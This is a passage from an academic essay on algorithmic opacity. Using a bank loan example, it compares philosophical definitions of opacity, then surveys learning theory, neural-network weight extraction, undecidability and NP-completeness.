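The physicists tried two versions of the particle. When it interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, the network could no longer pick it out once they removed the information about mass. When it interacted only with left-handed particles, the network kept some of its ability without that information, but did no better than guessing once they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart. They did not need to know how the network had changed during training to do any of this.

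What-opacity is close to ignorance of the function. If a network separates signal from background by mass, that is a general fact about which outputs go with which inputs, much like the short rule behind the bank's table. But a physicist who had the network's whole table might never notice the role of mass, just as the clerk with the card might never notice the rule. How-opacity is further from ignorance of the function, because it concerns how the network came to compute this function rather than another, and a person could know everything about the function without knowing that.

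Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, also distinguishes the external problem of validating a model against the world from the internal problem concerning the inferences the model makes. She argues that both become more demanding as inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a wrong conclusion, increases. On this view, two researchers with the same interests may need different amounts of transparency because a mistake would do more harm in one case than in the other.

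### Who is asking?

People also need different kinds of knowledge because they have different jobs. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, keeps Humphreys's idea that opacity is ignorance of relevant elements, but argues that what is relevant depends on a person's role. His example is a system that learns from a bank's past customers to estimate how risky a new loan would be. Using Marr's levels, he separates four questions:

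- *What does the system do?* The answer is a function *f* that gives a risk score for every combination of income, date of birth, address and so on. Zednik thinks this satisfies operators, such as the bank teller who types in the data.
- *Why does it do that?* The answer shows that *f* corresponds to some regularity in the world, such as a link between income and repayment. This is the question for the loan officer who acts on the score, the regulator, the applicant, and past customers whose records the system learned from.
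- *How does it do it?* The answer describes the steps between input and output. Engineers need it if they want to change the system's behaviour.
- *Where does it happen?* The answer identifies the physical parts that carry out the steps. It matters mostly to hardware engineers, but a customer may also want to know which country her data is in.

Answering "how" and "where" requires looking inside the system, but answering "why" requires looking at its environment. Making a system transparent to many people therefore doesn't require looking inside it.

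Zednik illustrates the difference between "what" and "why" with a story that he considers probably apocryphal. A neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but it did so by recognising the weather, because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud. He describes this as a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason. But an officer using the network who knew its *whole* function would know what it does with an enemy tank in sunshine, and would see the problem. The officer doesn't know the reason partly because he doesn't know the whole function, having seen outputs only for photographs in which the tanks and the weather went together.

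Something similar is true of the regulator. Zednik thinks the regulator is asking a why-question when she wants to find out whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with high risk. The function would tell her a lot about this, since it shows whether changing the place of birth changes the score. A teller operating the system can do her job if she knows the date format and which number to pass on, and she needs the score only for the customer in front of her. So the function, which is the complete answer to the what-question, seems more useful to the regulator than to the operator, to whom Zednik assigns that question.

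His distinction does show that the function account assumes people know what a function's inputs and outputs stand for. An applicant can learn from the bank's eight-row table that low debt would have got her the loan, but only because the columns have headings. If they were labelled *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the table would still specify the function, but it would be useless to her.

### A definition in epistemic logic

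Kubyshkina and Petrolo, who call an algorithm opaque to anyone who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output, also express this definition in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. They represent a person's uncertainty by a set of possible worlds, which are the ways things might be as far as she can tell. Each piece of evidence picks out some of these worlds. Three symbols then stand for three attitudes:

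- *K*(input): she knows the input, because it is present in every world she considers.
- □(procedure): she has evidence for the procedure, because at least one piece of her evidence picks out only worlds in which the algorithm has it.
- *B*(output): she believes the output, because it is true in every world that remains when she combines as much of her evidence as she consistently can.

With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the algorithm is opaque to her exactly when

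¬*K*(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬*B*(output).

Evidence in this logic can be false, so two of the conditions are easier to meet than the word "justification" suggests. Suppose a user has a brochure that describes the wrong procedure and says the results are correct. She then has "evidence for the procedure" and is justified in believing every output. If she also knows what she typed in, the algorithm counts as transparent to her, even though she is wrong about how it works.

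Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, call this first version too idealised and adapt it to classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. They imagine a classifier that decides whether a photo shows a dog by checking the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers. A user gives it a photo of a cat whose head matches a dog's. Their version weakens both conditions for justification. The user is justified about the input if she doesn't rule out that the photo has this combination of features, and about the output if she doesn't disbelieve the verdict.

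The condition on the procedure is now more demanding because it covers all possible inputs. In one of their examples, the user has evidence about how the classifier evaluates the cat but none about how it would evaluate a wolf, so the classifier is opaque to her. It is also opaque on the function account, since she doesn't know its output for a wolf. But if she had a complete list of the classifier's outputs and no evidence of how it reached them, she would meet only the function account's condition.

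### Four test cases

These accounts differ most clearly about people who know some things about an algorithm but not others. The verdicts in the table come from applying each definition to four such people.

| What the person knows | Function account | Creel | Kubyshkina and Petrolo | Zednik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure but not the function | opaque | transparent, if she can state the rules | transparent | opaque to anyone who needs to know what it does in general |
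| Both, but not the reasons for the design | transparent | transparent | transparent | opaque to anyone who asks why, if the reasons concern the world |
| Everything except the training history | transparent | partly opaque | opaque | opaque to people whose data it may have used |
| The function but not the procedure | transparent | opaque | opaque | opaque to engineers |

The regulator may know the procedure but not the function. For example, she may have the code of the sixty-question loan algorithm but be unable to work out whether it ever refuses someone with a steady job and low debt. Whether she could remain unable to do so however long she studied the code is a question for the theory of computation. She knows what she enters, has excellent evidence for the procedure, and believes the outputs, so the algorithm is transparent by Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition. Creel would also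 call it transparent if the regulator can state its high-level rules, but not if the code is so tangled that she can only follow it line by line.

The function account handles this case best. The regulator wanted to know which outputs the algorithm gives for which inputs, and she still doesn't know after reading the code, so it would be wrong to call the algorithm transparent because she has read it.

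**The function and the procedure but not the reasons.** In the eight-row version, suppose that a journalist has the table, the short rule and the code but doesn't know why the bank chose this rule. On almost every account, nothing is opaque to her. Zednik's why-question comes closest to her complaint, but it concerns how the rule relates to the world, not the manager's motives. Repayment records would show her whether the rule fits the world, but she has to ask the manager why the bank chose it.

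A drawback of the function account is that it leaves out reasons, which are often what people want when they complain about opaque decisions. But if the manager copied the rule from a competitor without thinking, there is no reason behind the rule for the journalist to discover, and more transparency about the algorithm wouldn't produce one.

**Only the training history is unknown.** Suppose engineers got the weights for the single unit that computes the loan rule by training it on old customer files, which the bank has since destroyed. Anyone can check all eight rows by hand, so the function is completely known. How-opacity in Boge's sense remains, because nobody can now trace how the files led to these weights. Transparency is also incomplete on Creel's account, because her functional transparency covers the learning algorithm as well as the learned one, and she counts knowledge of the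 training data as run transparency.

The two papers on epistemic logic treat this case differently. In the 2022 paper, Kubyshkina and Petrolo say that a user of a face-recognition network who doesn't know the training images faces *input* opacity. The 2023 paper, by Petrolo and colleagues, instead makes the training set part of the *procedure*. But its formal condition for the procedure mentions only a process that takes each item through its features to a verdict, and a person could satisfy that condition without having seen any of the training images. The lost files therefore make the unit opaque under the 2022 definition but not under the 2023 formal condition.

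The missing history can matter even when the function is known. A former customer may want to know whether the bank used her file, and she cannot learn that from any number of inputs and outputs. The history can also help with repairs. Creel describes how Google researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of dumbbells and got dumbbells with arms attached. They suspected that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Someone who knew the function would know that an arm makes the network more likely to report a dumbbell. But the lack of armless dumbbells in the training pictures is part of the network's history, and knowing about it suggests adding some and training the network again.

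**The function but not the procedure.** The owner of a calculator that nobody can open could still learn its function by testing every input. If it multiplies two whole numbers of up to four digits each, there are 100 million possible pairs, and a machine entering one pair per second could test them all in a little over three years. If every answer were correct, the owner would know the calculator's function, but not whether it adds repeatedly, multiplies column by column, or looks up the answers in a stored list.

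This calculator is transparent on the function account but opaque on accounts that require knowledge of the procedure. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (2024), a review of ways to model people who interact with machines, defines a model as opaque if it can be understood only by interpreting its outputs, so the calculator is opaque by that definition too.

### Is the sealed calculator a counterexample?

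A sealed device with visible inputs and outputs is the textbook example of a black box. If it isn't opaque on the function account, one might conclude that the account is about something other than opacity.

A defender can reply that "black box" describes a person's access, whereas "opaque" describes what she can come to know. Sealing the calculator's case closes off one way of learning about it, but the owner has learned the function in another way. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* reports the cybernetician Ashby's even stronger view that no real object is transparent in itself and that only an observer's knowledge and experience make it so. The review finds this view too broad to work with, so it adopts the narrower definition.

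The defender can also ask how much of the inside a person would have to see. If the owner opened the case, she would find chips, which are also sealed boxes with inputs and outputs. The chips contain transistors, and most people who design circuits don't think about the quantum physics of each one. If any hidden mechanism made a device opaque, no device would be transparent. Someone who thinks the procedure matters can avoid this by choosing a level, as Creel does when she asks for the algorithm. But they then have to explain why the calculator is opaque to a person who doesn't know about column multiplication, but not to a person who doesn't know about transistors. The natural explanation is that different people need to understand different levels, and a person who only wants correct products doesn't need to understand any of them.

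This reply also explains why hidden procedures usually do bother people. Users of most black boxes have seen only a small share of the outputs, and they hope to learn the rest by looking inside. The calculator's owner has already seen every product, so opening the case can't reveal another, just as opening the eight-row loan algorithm can't reveal a ninth kind of applicant.

I think this is right about prediction, but people want to know procedures for other purposes too.

 

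An engineer who has to make the calculator handle five-digit numbers needs to know the procedure, and so does anyone who wants to know why it gave 5,535 for 123 × 45. Creel points out that, on mechanistic accounts of explanation, answering that question requires knowing the parts and how they interact, not just the inputs and outputs. Zednik uses a supermarket cash register as a similar example. Cashiers, customers and tax auditors each have questions about it, but only the people who build and maintain it have to look inside.

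Understanding multiplication is different from understanding the calculator. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the common view that a model provides understanding only if people understand the model, and contrasts it with Sullivan's claim that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". The calculator example doesn't settle this dispute, because the calculator's owner could read through 100 million products without learning why the order of the two numbers never matters, and she wouldn't learn that from the wiring either.

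The function account is hardest to defend when people care about the procedure for its own sake. Suppose the bank's algorithm sends each applicant's answers to an outside firm, ignores the firm's reply, and then applies the usual rule. The table has the same eight rows as before. An applicant who knows the whole table doesn't know that the bank is telling an outside firm about her debts, and she would have good reason to object. A defender of the function account has to say that the algorithm isn't opaque to her, although part of its procedure is hidden. This is consistent, but most people don't use "opaque" that way, and the applicant still needs someone to read the code to find out where her answers go.

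## When can the function not be reconstructed from observed inputs and outputs?

Most people who want to know what an algorithm does don't have its code. They have some input-output pairs, and can sometimes query the algorithm for more. Whether they can work out the remaining pairs depends on how many functions fit the pairs they have and whether anyone could find the right function in a reasonable time.

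### Counting the candidates

Each of the eight rows in the loan table can contain "approve" or "refuse", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions of three yes/no questions. Each new row an observer sees rules out half of the remaining functions. After five rows, eight functions remain, because there are 2 × 2 × 2 ways to fill in the other three rows.

For any applicant in the three unseen rows, four of the eight remaining functions approve her and four refuse her. If the observer has no reason to favour some functions over others, the five observed rows provide no information about whether this applicant will be approved.

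With thirty yes-or-no questions, the table has about a billion rows, so a million queries would cover less than a tenth of a percent of it. The functions that fit all million replies would still be evenly split on the output for each unseen row.

Yet people regularly predict outputs they haven't seen, and they are often right, because they assume the bank uses only certain kinds of function. If they are justified in assuming enough about the function, a few queries can determine every entry in a huge table.

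### Four queries or a billion

Suppose an observer knows that an algorithm computes a linear score from the three loan questions, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and that it displays the score:

score = *a* × job + *b* × debt + *c* × default + *d*

She has four numbers to find: three weights and the intercept *d*. A form with three "no" answers gives her *d*. Three more forms, each with a single "yes", give her one weight each. If the scores are 0, 2, −1 and −1, then *d* is 0 and the weights are 2, −1 and −1, and she can fill in the other four rows without submitting more forms. If the inputs were sums of money instead of yes/no answers, the same number of queries would determine infinitely many outputs.

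She does have to choose the queries well, because she can't learn *c* without submitting a form that shows a past default. She also has to see the scores. If the bank tells her only "refuse, approve, refuse, refuse", she can't tell whether a steady job makes up for high debt.

Suppose instead that the algorithm accepts one secret string of *n* bits and rejects every other string, like a combination lock. This rule is as easy to describe as the linear score, but the observer may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find it, which is more than a billion when *n* is 30. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves this by imagining an adversary who hasn't yet chosen the secret. Whatever string the observer tries, the adversary answers "no" and crosses it off. The answers are consistent with every string still on the list, so the observer can't be certain of the secret until only one of the 2ⁿ strings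 is left.

Almost every answer about the lock rules out only one string. If each answer ruled out half the remaining candidates, thirty queries would be enough. The number of candidates therefore matters less than how well the available queries separate them.

These two cases can also occur together. On a form with thirty yes/no questions, 31 queries are enough to determine a linear score. Suppose the algorithm computes a linear score for every combination of answers except a secret one, which gets the highest possible score. An observer who assumes the whole algorithm is linear will almost certainly get 31 replies that fit her assumption. Her reconstruction will be wrong about only one of more than a billion combinations, but to rule out such an exception by queries alone, she would have to try them all.

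So her queries can't fully justify the assumption that makes them so informative. The justification has to come from somewhere else, such as the code, the bank's engineers or a law that requires linear scores. If opacity depends on what a person can work out from the information she has, that information must include this sort of background knowledge. An algorithm can then be opaque to one person but not to another with identical logs, because only the second knows what kind of function it computes.

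### Machines that remember

Many algorithms respond to a query partly on the basis of earlier ones. A bank's system might keep a record of applications and treat a person's second application differently from the first. The input is then the whole sequence of applications, and the system's response depends on an internal state that the observer can't see.

The mathematician Edward Moore studied experiments on such machines in 1956. One of his results was that an experimenter may be unable to find out which state a machine started in, even if she knows exactly how the machine works. Consider a device with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lamp that is on only in state D:

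| State | Lamp | After pressing 0 | After pressing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

The experimenter has this table and finds the lamp off. Suppose the device is in state A. If she presses 0, the lamp comes on, so the device must have been in A or C. Both states lead to D, so the device's later behavior can't reveal which one it was in. If she presses 1 instead, the lamp stays off, so the device must have been in A or B, and both lead to C. Either button narrows down the starting state, but once she presses one, she can no longer learn what the other would have told her about it.

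She could solve the problem by restarting the device or by testing a second copy in the same state. An applicant usually can't do either. If the bank remembers her first application, she can't find out how it would have answered a different first application.

Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it in advance. If her longest test consists of *k* button presses, some larger machine behaves identically for *k* presses and differently afterwards, so she needs to know a limit on the number of states. If she can restart the machine, and knows that it has at most *n* states and answers only "accept" or "reject", trying every sequence of up to 2*n* − 2 presses is enough to identify it. For twenty states and two buttons, that means about 550 billion sequences.

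### Learning with a teacher who gives counterexamples

In 1987 Angluin found a much faster way to identify such machines, provided that the learner has some help. The machines in question are finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols one at a time, moves between a limited number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on where it ends up. The learner can ask two kinds of question:

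- In a *membership query*, she chooses a string and learns whether the automaton accepts it. This is an ordinary query to a black box.
- In an *equivalence query*, she proposes a complete automaton and asks a teacher whether it computes the right function. If it doesn't, the teacher gives her a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

Angluin's method, called L*, finds hidden states by their effect on the answers. Two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces different answers. The learner therefore keeps a list of strings that lead to the states found so far, and a list of endings that tell those states apart. It extends each string on the first list by one symbol and checks whether the result behaves like a known state. If it doesn't, the extended string leads to a new state. When the learner finds no more new states, it builds an automaton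 and submits it to the teacher.

*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, works through an automaton that accepts a string of a's and b's when the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4:

1. The learner starts with the empty string, which the automaton rejects. It also rejects "a" and "b", so she proposes a machine with one state that rejects everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample "bbb".
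2. She finds that the automaton accepts "b" followed by "bb" but rejects "bb" alone, so "b" must lead to a second state. Her new machine has two states but still rejects everything, and the teacher can give her "bbb" again.
3. This time she finds that "bb" leads to a third state, because adding a "b" makes the automaton accept. Extending "bb" by one symbol then gives her a fourth state. The teacher confirms that the machine with four states is correct.

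Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning an automaton with *m* states takes at most *m* equivalence queries. If the alphabet has *s* symbols and the longest counterexample has *n* symbols, the learner also makes at most *m*²(1 + *s*) + *m* log₂ *n* membership queries. For twenty states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 64 symbols, this is at most 1,320 membership queries instead of 550 billion.

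Counterexamples make this possible. An automaton with *n* + 2 states can work like a combination lock, accepting only one string of length *n*. As Angluin points out, a learner who has only membership queries may again need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, and it doesn't help if the teacher also answers her guesses with just "yes" or "no". But a teacher who gives counterexamples has to reveal the string when the learner proposes a machine that rejects everything, because that string is the only counterexample.

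Counterexamples without membership queries aren't enough either. The abstract of *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports that a learner limited to equivalence queries can't learn finite automata in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

In practice, the teacher is hard to find. Someone who can compare a proposed function with the real one and find any disagreement must already know a great deal about the real one, and black-box access doesn't provide such a person. Applicants who complain can fill a small part of this role. If a regulator publishes her best description of the bank's rule, anyone whose letter contradicts it can send her a counterexample. But if nobody complains, she can't conclude that her description is right.

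### Being approximately right

Angluin suggests replacing the teacher with tests on randomly drawn inputs. The learner compares the real outputs with those of her proposed function and treats any disagreement as a counterexample. If enough tests pass, she accepts the function, confident that it is rarely wrong but no longer certain that it is exactly right.

Leslie Valiant made this goal precise in 1984. Inputs arrive at random according to some fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't need to know. A proposed function is *approximately correct* if it gives the wrong output with probability at most ε on an input from that distribution. The learner must find such a function with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. This is called *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning.

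If the true function belongs to a finite set *H* of candidates, a simple formula gives a sufficient number *m* of random examples:

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

The proof starts with a bad candidate, meaning one that is wrong more than ε of the time. It fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and all *m* examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

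Suppose that the bank's form lists twenty warning signs. The observer knows that the bank chose some of these signs and refuses anyone who has at least one of the chosen ones, but not which signs it chose. There are 2²⁰ possible choices, a little over a million. With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives

*m* ≥ 100 × (13.86 + 4.61) ≈ 1,850.

So if she collects about 1,850 random decisions and finds a rule of this form that fits them all, she can be 99% confident that it is wrong about at most 1% of applicants. Doubling the number of candidate rules would require only about 69 more decisions, because the formula depends on the logarithm of |*H*|.

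But she still has to make assumptions. If she allows every possible function of thirty yes/no questions, |*H*| is 2 to the power of 2³⁰, and the formula gives a required sample of about 74 billion examples, when the whole table has only about a billion rows.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate within small groups. Suppose that one of the twenty warning signs appears on only one form in 5,000. In a random sample of 1,850 forms, the observer has about a 70% chance of never seeing it. She might then pick a rule that ignores the sign and is wrong about nearly everyone who has it, and her rule's overall error rate would still be well within the permitted 1%.

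Angluin's combination lock is an extreme case. Identifying the secret *n*-bit string exactly can require 2ⁿ − 1 queries, but PAC learning requires a number of random examples that grows only in proportion to *n*. If the secret string never appears in the sample, the learner may name any string it hasn't seen. That answer will probably be wrong and fail to open the lock, but it counts as a success because the secret string is rare enough that the mistake hardly affects the average error.

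The observer's rule may also fail on a different distribution of applicants. If one form in five at another branch has the rare warning sign, the rule could be wrong about a fifth of the applicants there. The formula doesn't apply to that branch, because its applicants don't come from the population she sampled. The regulator also has to certify that an algorithm *never* refuses someone with a steady job and low debt, and no random sample of ordinary size can support that claim.

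### When the data are sufficient and nobody can use them

The formula assumes that the learner can find a candidate that fits her examples. With a million candidates, a computer can try them all. But if a secret 128-bit key determines the function, there are 2¹²⁸ candidates. By the formula, about 9,300 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.01, but trying every key at a billion billion per second would take around ten trillion years.

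A cleverer strategy may not help. Angluin describes one in which the learner always predicts the answer that most of the remaining candidates would give. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of those candidates, so 128 counterexamples would be enough for 2¹²⁸ candidates. But carrying out this strategy directly requires a list of all the candidates, which Angluin notes is infeasible in most cases.

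Some functions, such as the linear score, have a structure that lets a learner avoid the search. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) showed how to construct functions that have no structure a feasible method could use. The paper begins with a remark by Alan Turing, who had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried.

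A *pseudorandom* function comes from a collection in which a *k*-bit key identifies each function, and anyone with the key can compute the function's outputs quickly. No polynomial-time method can distinguish a randomly chosen member of the collection from a function whose outputs are all random, even if the method can query the function on inputs of its choice.

Goldreich and colleagues also describe the third property as an exam. The examinee first queries the function as many times as she can. She then picks an input she hasn't tried, and the examiner shows her the true output and a random number, in random order. If the function is pseudorandom, her chance of picking the true output is not much better than one half, so she can't reliably recognise the output, let alone predict it.

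An observer can have enough information to determine a function and still be unable to reconstruct it. If the function has a 128-bit key and 128-bit outputs, each reply provides 128 bits, so two or three replies should usually be enough to rule out every wrong key. In principle, the observer could then work out the entire function, but she can't do the computation this requires.

The construction depends on the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers have good candidates, but nobody has proved that any of them is one-way. One-wayness alone also doesn't make outputs unpredictable. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that is apparently hard to invert, though someone who knows its inverse for two numbers can easily work out the inverse for their product. Their construction hides such regularities from any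 observer with limited computing power. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* surveys later work, with applications that range from authenticating messages to explaining why some results in complexity theory are so hard to prove.

The same kind of obstacle appears in classes of functions that, unlike pseudorandom functions, nobody designed to be unpredictable. One of these classes consists of Boolean formulae, which combine yes/no inputs with "and", "or" and "not", much like the short rule for the loan table. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* proves that a fast method for learning all such formulae from random examples, or all finite automata, would also break several well-known cryptosystems. This holds even if the learner doesn't have to produce a formula or an automaton, because any program that predicted the outputs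 well would be enough to break the cryptosystems.

Their result about automata doesn't conflict with Angluin's method, because a learner who uses L* chooses her own queries and receives counterexamples. However, Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, extend the hardness result for Boolean formulae to learners who can make membership queries, assuming that certain problems in number theory, such as breaking RSA, are intractable. The result also covers threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are networks of units like the one that computes the loan rule. Each unit outputs only whether its total reaches a threshold.

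All of these theorems show that no fast method works for *every* formula or circuit in a class. The difficult members are those that carry out something like encryption. A bank's lending rule is unlikely to be one of them, but an observer with only black-box access can't easily rule that out. Someone who wanted to make a lending rule hard to reconstruct could also build a pseudorandom function into it.

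### Recovering a neural network from queries

Despite these results, researchers have recovered the weights of some neural networks from queries alone. This is possible because numerical outputs provide far more information than yes-or-no answers.

Most of this work concerns networks whose units follow a rule called ReLU, which passes on a unit's total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of such a network changes in a straight line as the input changes, until a unit switches on or off and the slope changes. An observer can get information about the weights of individual units from where the slope changes and by how much. She can therefore study one unit at a time, which she can't do with the digits of a combination lock.

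*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces the problem back three decades and describes recent progress. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered the sizes of the weights with a polynomial number of queries, but they still had to guess some of the signs, which took exponential time. Later researchers found the signs in polynomial time.

Reconstruction is harder if the network outputs only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". The first published method for this case, from 2024, takes exponential time. A later method takes polynomial time. It examines the boundary between two labels, which bends where a unit switches on or off.

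A polynomial-time method can still be slow. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, one step of the earlier polynomial method, sorting boundary points into groups, would have taken 847 hours for 2,000 points, while the paper's new method took about a minute. Whether the earlier method is polynomial is also disputed, as the title of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) indicates.

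These methods also rely on assumptions about the network. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), which extends the approach to networks with more layers, considers only fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers a variant of ReLU and reports that extraction takes a polynomial number of queries and steps when observers can see the network's scores. Observers have usually needed to know the architecture in advance, including the number of layers and the number of units in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove that requirement. All of this work concerns networks that always give the same output for the same input, but many deployed systems can give different outputs.

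The successes are consistent with the hardness theorems. The networks in these experiments differ greatly from a network built to carry out encryption, and an observer who sees exact numerical outputs gets much more information than one who sees a single bit.

*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that a restricted class of networks can be approximately reconstructed from queries. The units in these networks raise their totals to a power instead of applying ReLU. With a probability of at least 0.99, the method finds a network whose average squared error is at most ε. Like Valiant's guarantee, this one allows a small chance of failure and some error. Because the error is averaged over inputs from a normal distribution, the copy may be badly wrong about inputs that are rare in that distribution. The method runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of layers, but the upper bound on its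 number of queries has an exponent that grows with the square of the number of layers, so the bound soon becomes enormous as networks get deeper.

*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), however, cites a proof by the mathematician Charles Fefferman that, under suitable assumptions, exact knowledge of a network's function is enough to reconstruct its weights. The owner of the sealed calculator couldn't infer its procedure from the products it computed, but if an observer already knows that a device is a neural network of the right kind, far fewer internal structures are consistent with its complete function.

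Someone who recovers a network's exact weights can run a copy on any input without access to the original. But this only gives them what the network's developers already had, and the developers may still be unable to say what the network does across all its inputs.

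## Can the function stay unknown when the code is open?

A regulator who has an algorithm's code usually still needs a proof to know what it does with *every* input, and for some very short programs, no one has been able to find one.

### A program that fits on a postcard

A simple procedure takes a positive whole number. If the number is 1, the procedure stops and outputs "done". If the number is even, the procedure halves it; otherwise, it triples the number and adds 1. It then repeats these steps with the result. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1.

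The mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937. The Collatz conjecture holds that the procedure reaches 1 from every starting number. If that is true, the input-output function is very simple, because it returns "done" for every positive whole number. Computers have confirmed this for every number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved it for the rest. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

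There are partial results. ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists a manuscript from September 2026 that claims one. According to the manuscript, below any sufficiently large limit, at least some fixed fraction of the numbers *n* reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(*n*) steps, or about 145 steps for a number near a million. The fraction could be tiny, and the result does not cover the other numbers.

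A number that never reached 1 would either enter a loop or grow without limit. Running the code would eventually expose a loop, because some number would repeat. But if a number grew without limit, an observer would only ever see a run that hadn't stopped yet, so she might be unable to find even one row of the function by running the code. Kleene required an algorithm to halt with an answer, so nobody knows whether this procedure is an algorithm for all positive whole numbers.

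### What no program can work out about all programs

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there can't be a program that reads any code and determines whether it halts. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no.

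When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about a program's function. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any loan program, whether it ever refuses anyone. For any program P and input *x*, we can write a loan program N that responds to every application by running P on *x*, discarding the result, and then refusing the application. N refuses everyone if P halts on *x*, and no one if P runs forever. Running the checker on N would therefore determine whether P halts on *x*, which Turing showed no program can do in every case.

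The same argument works for any property that depends only on a program's function and that some programs have and others lack. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and that some program Q has it. Let N be a program that runs P on *x* and then does whatever Q does. N has the property exactly when P halts on *x*. (If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.) For example, no checker can tell for every program whether it computes addition.

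A loan program could be written to refuse an application only after finding a Collatz loop other than the one through 1, 4 and 2. A regulator who had these few lines of code could find out whether the program ever refuses anyone only by settling whether such a loop exists, which is an open question in mathematics.

### What the two theorems leave open

The two theorems rule out a single method that is always right and always finishes, but they don't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Slow-add2 has infinitely many input-output pairs, and the short argument about the constant total settles them all. The theorems also allow tools that sometimes answer "don't know", which people who analyse software use all the time. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can answer the Collatz question for a whole family of similar procedures, but his proof leaves open whether someone will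 answer it for the original.

A stronger result applies to anyone who reasons from a fixed set of axioms. Consider a program that searches through all the proofs the axioms allow and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that consistent axioms of the usual kind, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program runs forever. A person could still learn that it does by relying on further axioms, if she had good reason to trust them.

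Rice's theorem also concerns only a program's function. Anyone can check whether the bank's code contains an instruction to send data to an outside firm, and if it contains none, the applicant knows that the program doesn't send any. If there is one, finding out whether the program ever reaches it can be as hard as the halting problem.

If time doesn't matter, a person with a program's code often can't settle many more questions about its function than a person who can only make queries. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, proved a theorem about this for programs that halt on every whole number. If some method can always settle a yes/no question about such a program's function from the code, then another method can settle it from a finite number of queries. The main advantage of having the code is that it can make finding the answer much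 faster.

### Questions about finite tables

The sixty-question loan algorithm has a finite table, so the regulator can in principle find out anything about its function by trying every row. But at a billion rows per second, that would take decades, and every additional yes/no question doubles the time. With 128 questions, it would take about 10²² years.

The regulator might learn more by reading the code. Engineers can write any rule of this kind as a Boolean circuit, which passes yes/no inputs through "and", "or" and "not" gates to a single output of 1 or 0. They can design the circuit to output 1 when the algorithm refuses an applicant with a steady job and low debt. The regulator then needs to know whether any input makes it output 1.

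This problem is *NP-complete*. It is in the class NP because one applicant's answers are enough to prove a "yes", and anyone can check them quickly. It is complete because a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every other problem in NP. Checking a proposed solution to any of those problems is a short computation, so it can be written as a circuit that takes the proposed solution as input and outputs 1 if it is correct. The original problem has a solution exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1.

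Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, no fast method can answer the regulator's question for every circuit.

The guarantee she wants is the "no" answer, which is harder to prove than a "yes". Nobody knows whether a "no" always has a short proof, and the usual conjecture is that for some circuits no short proof exists.

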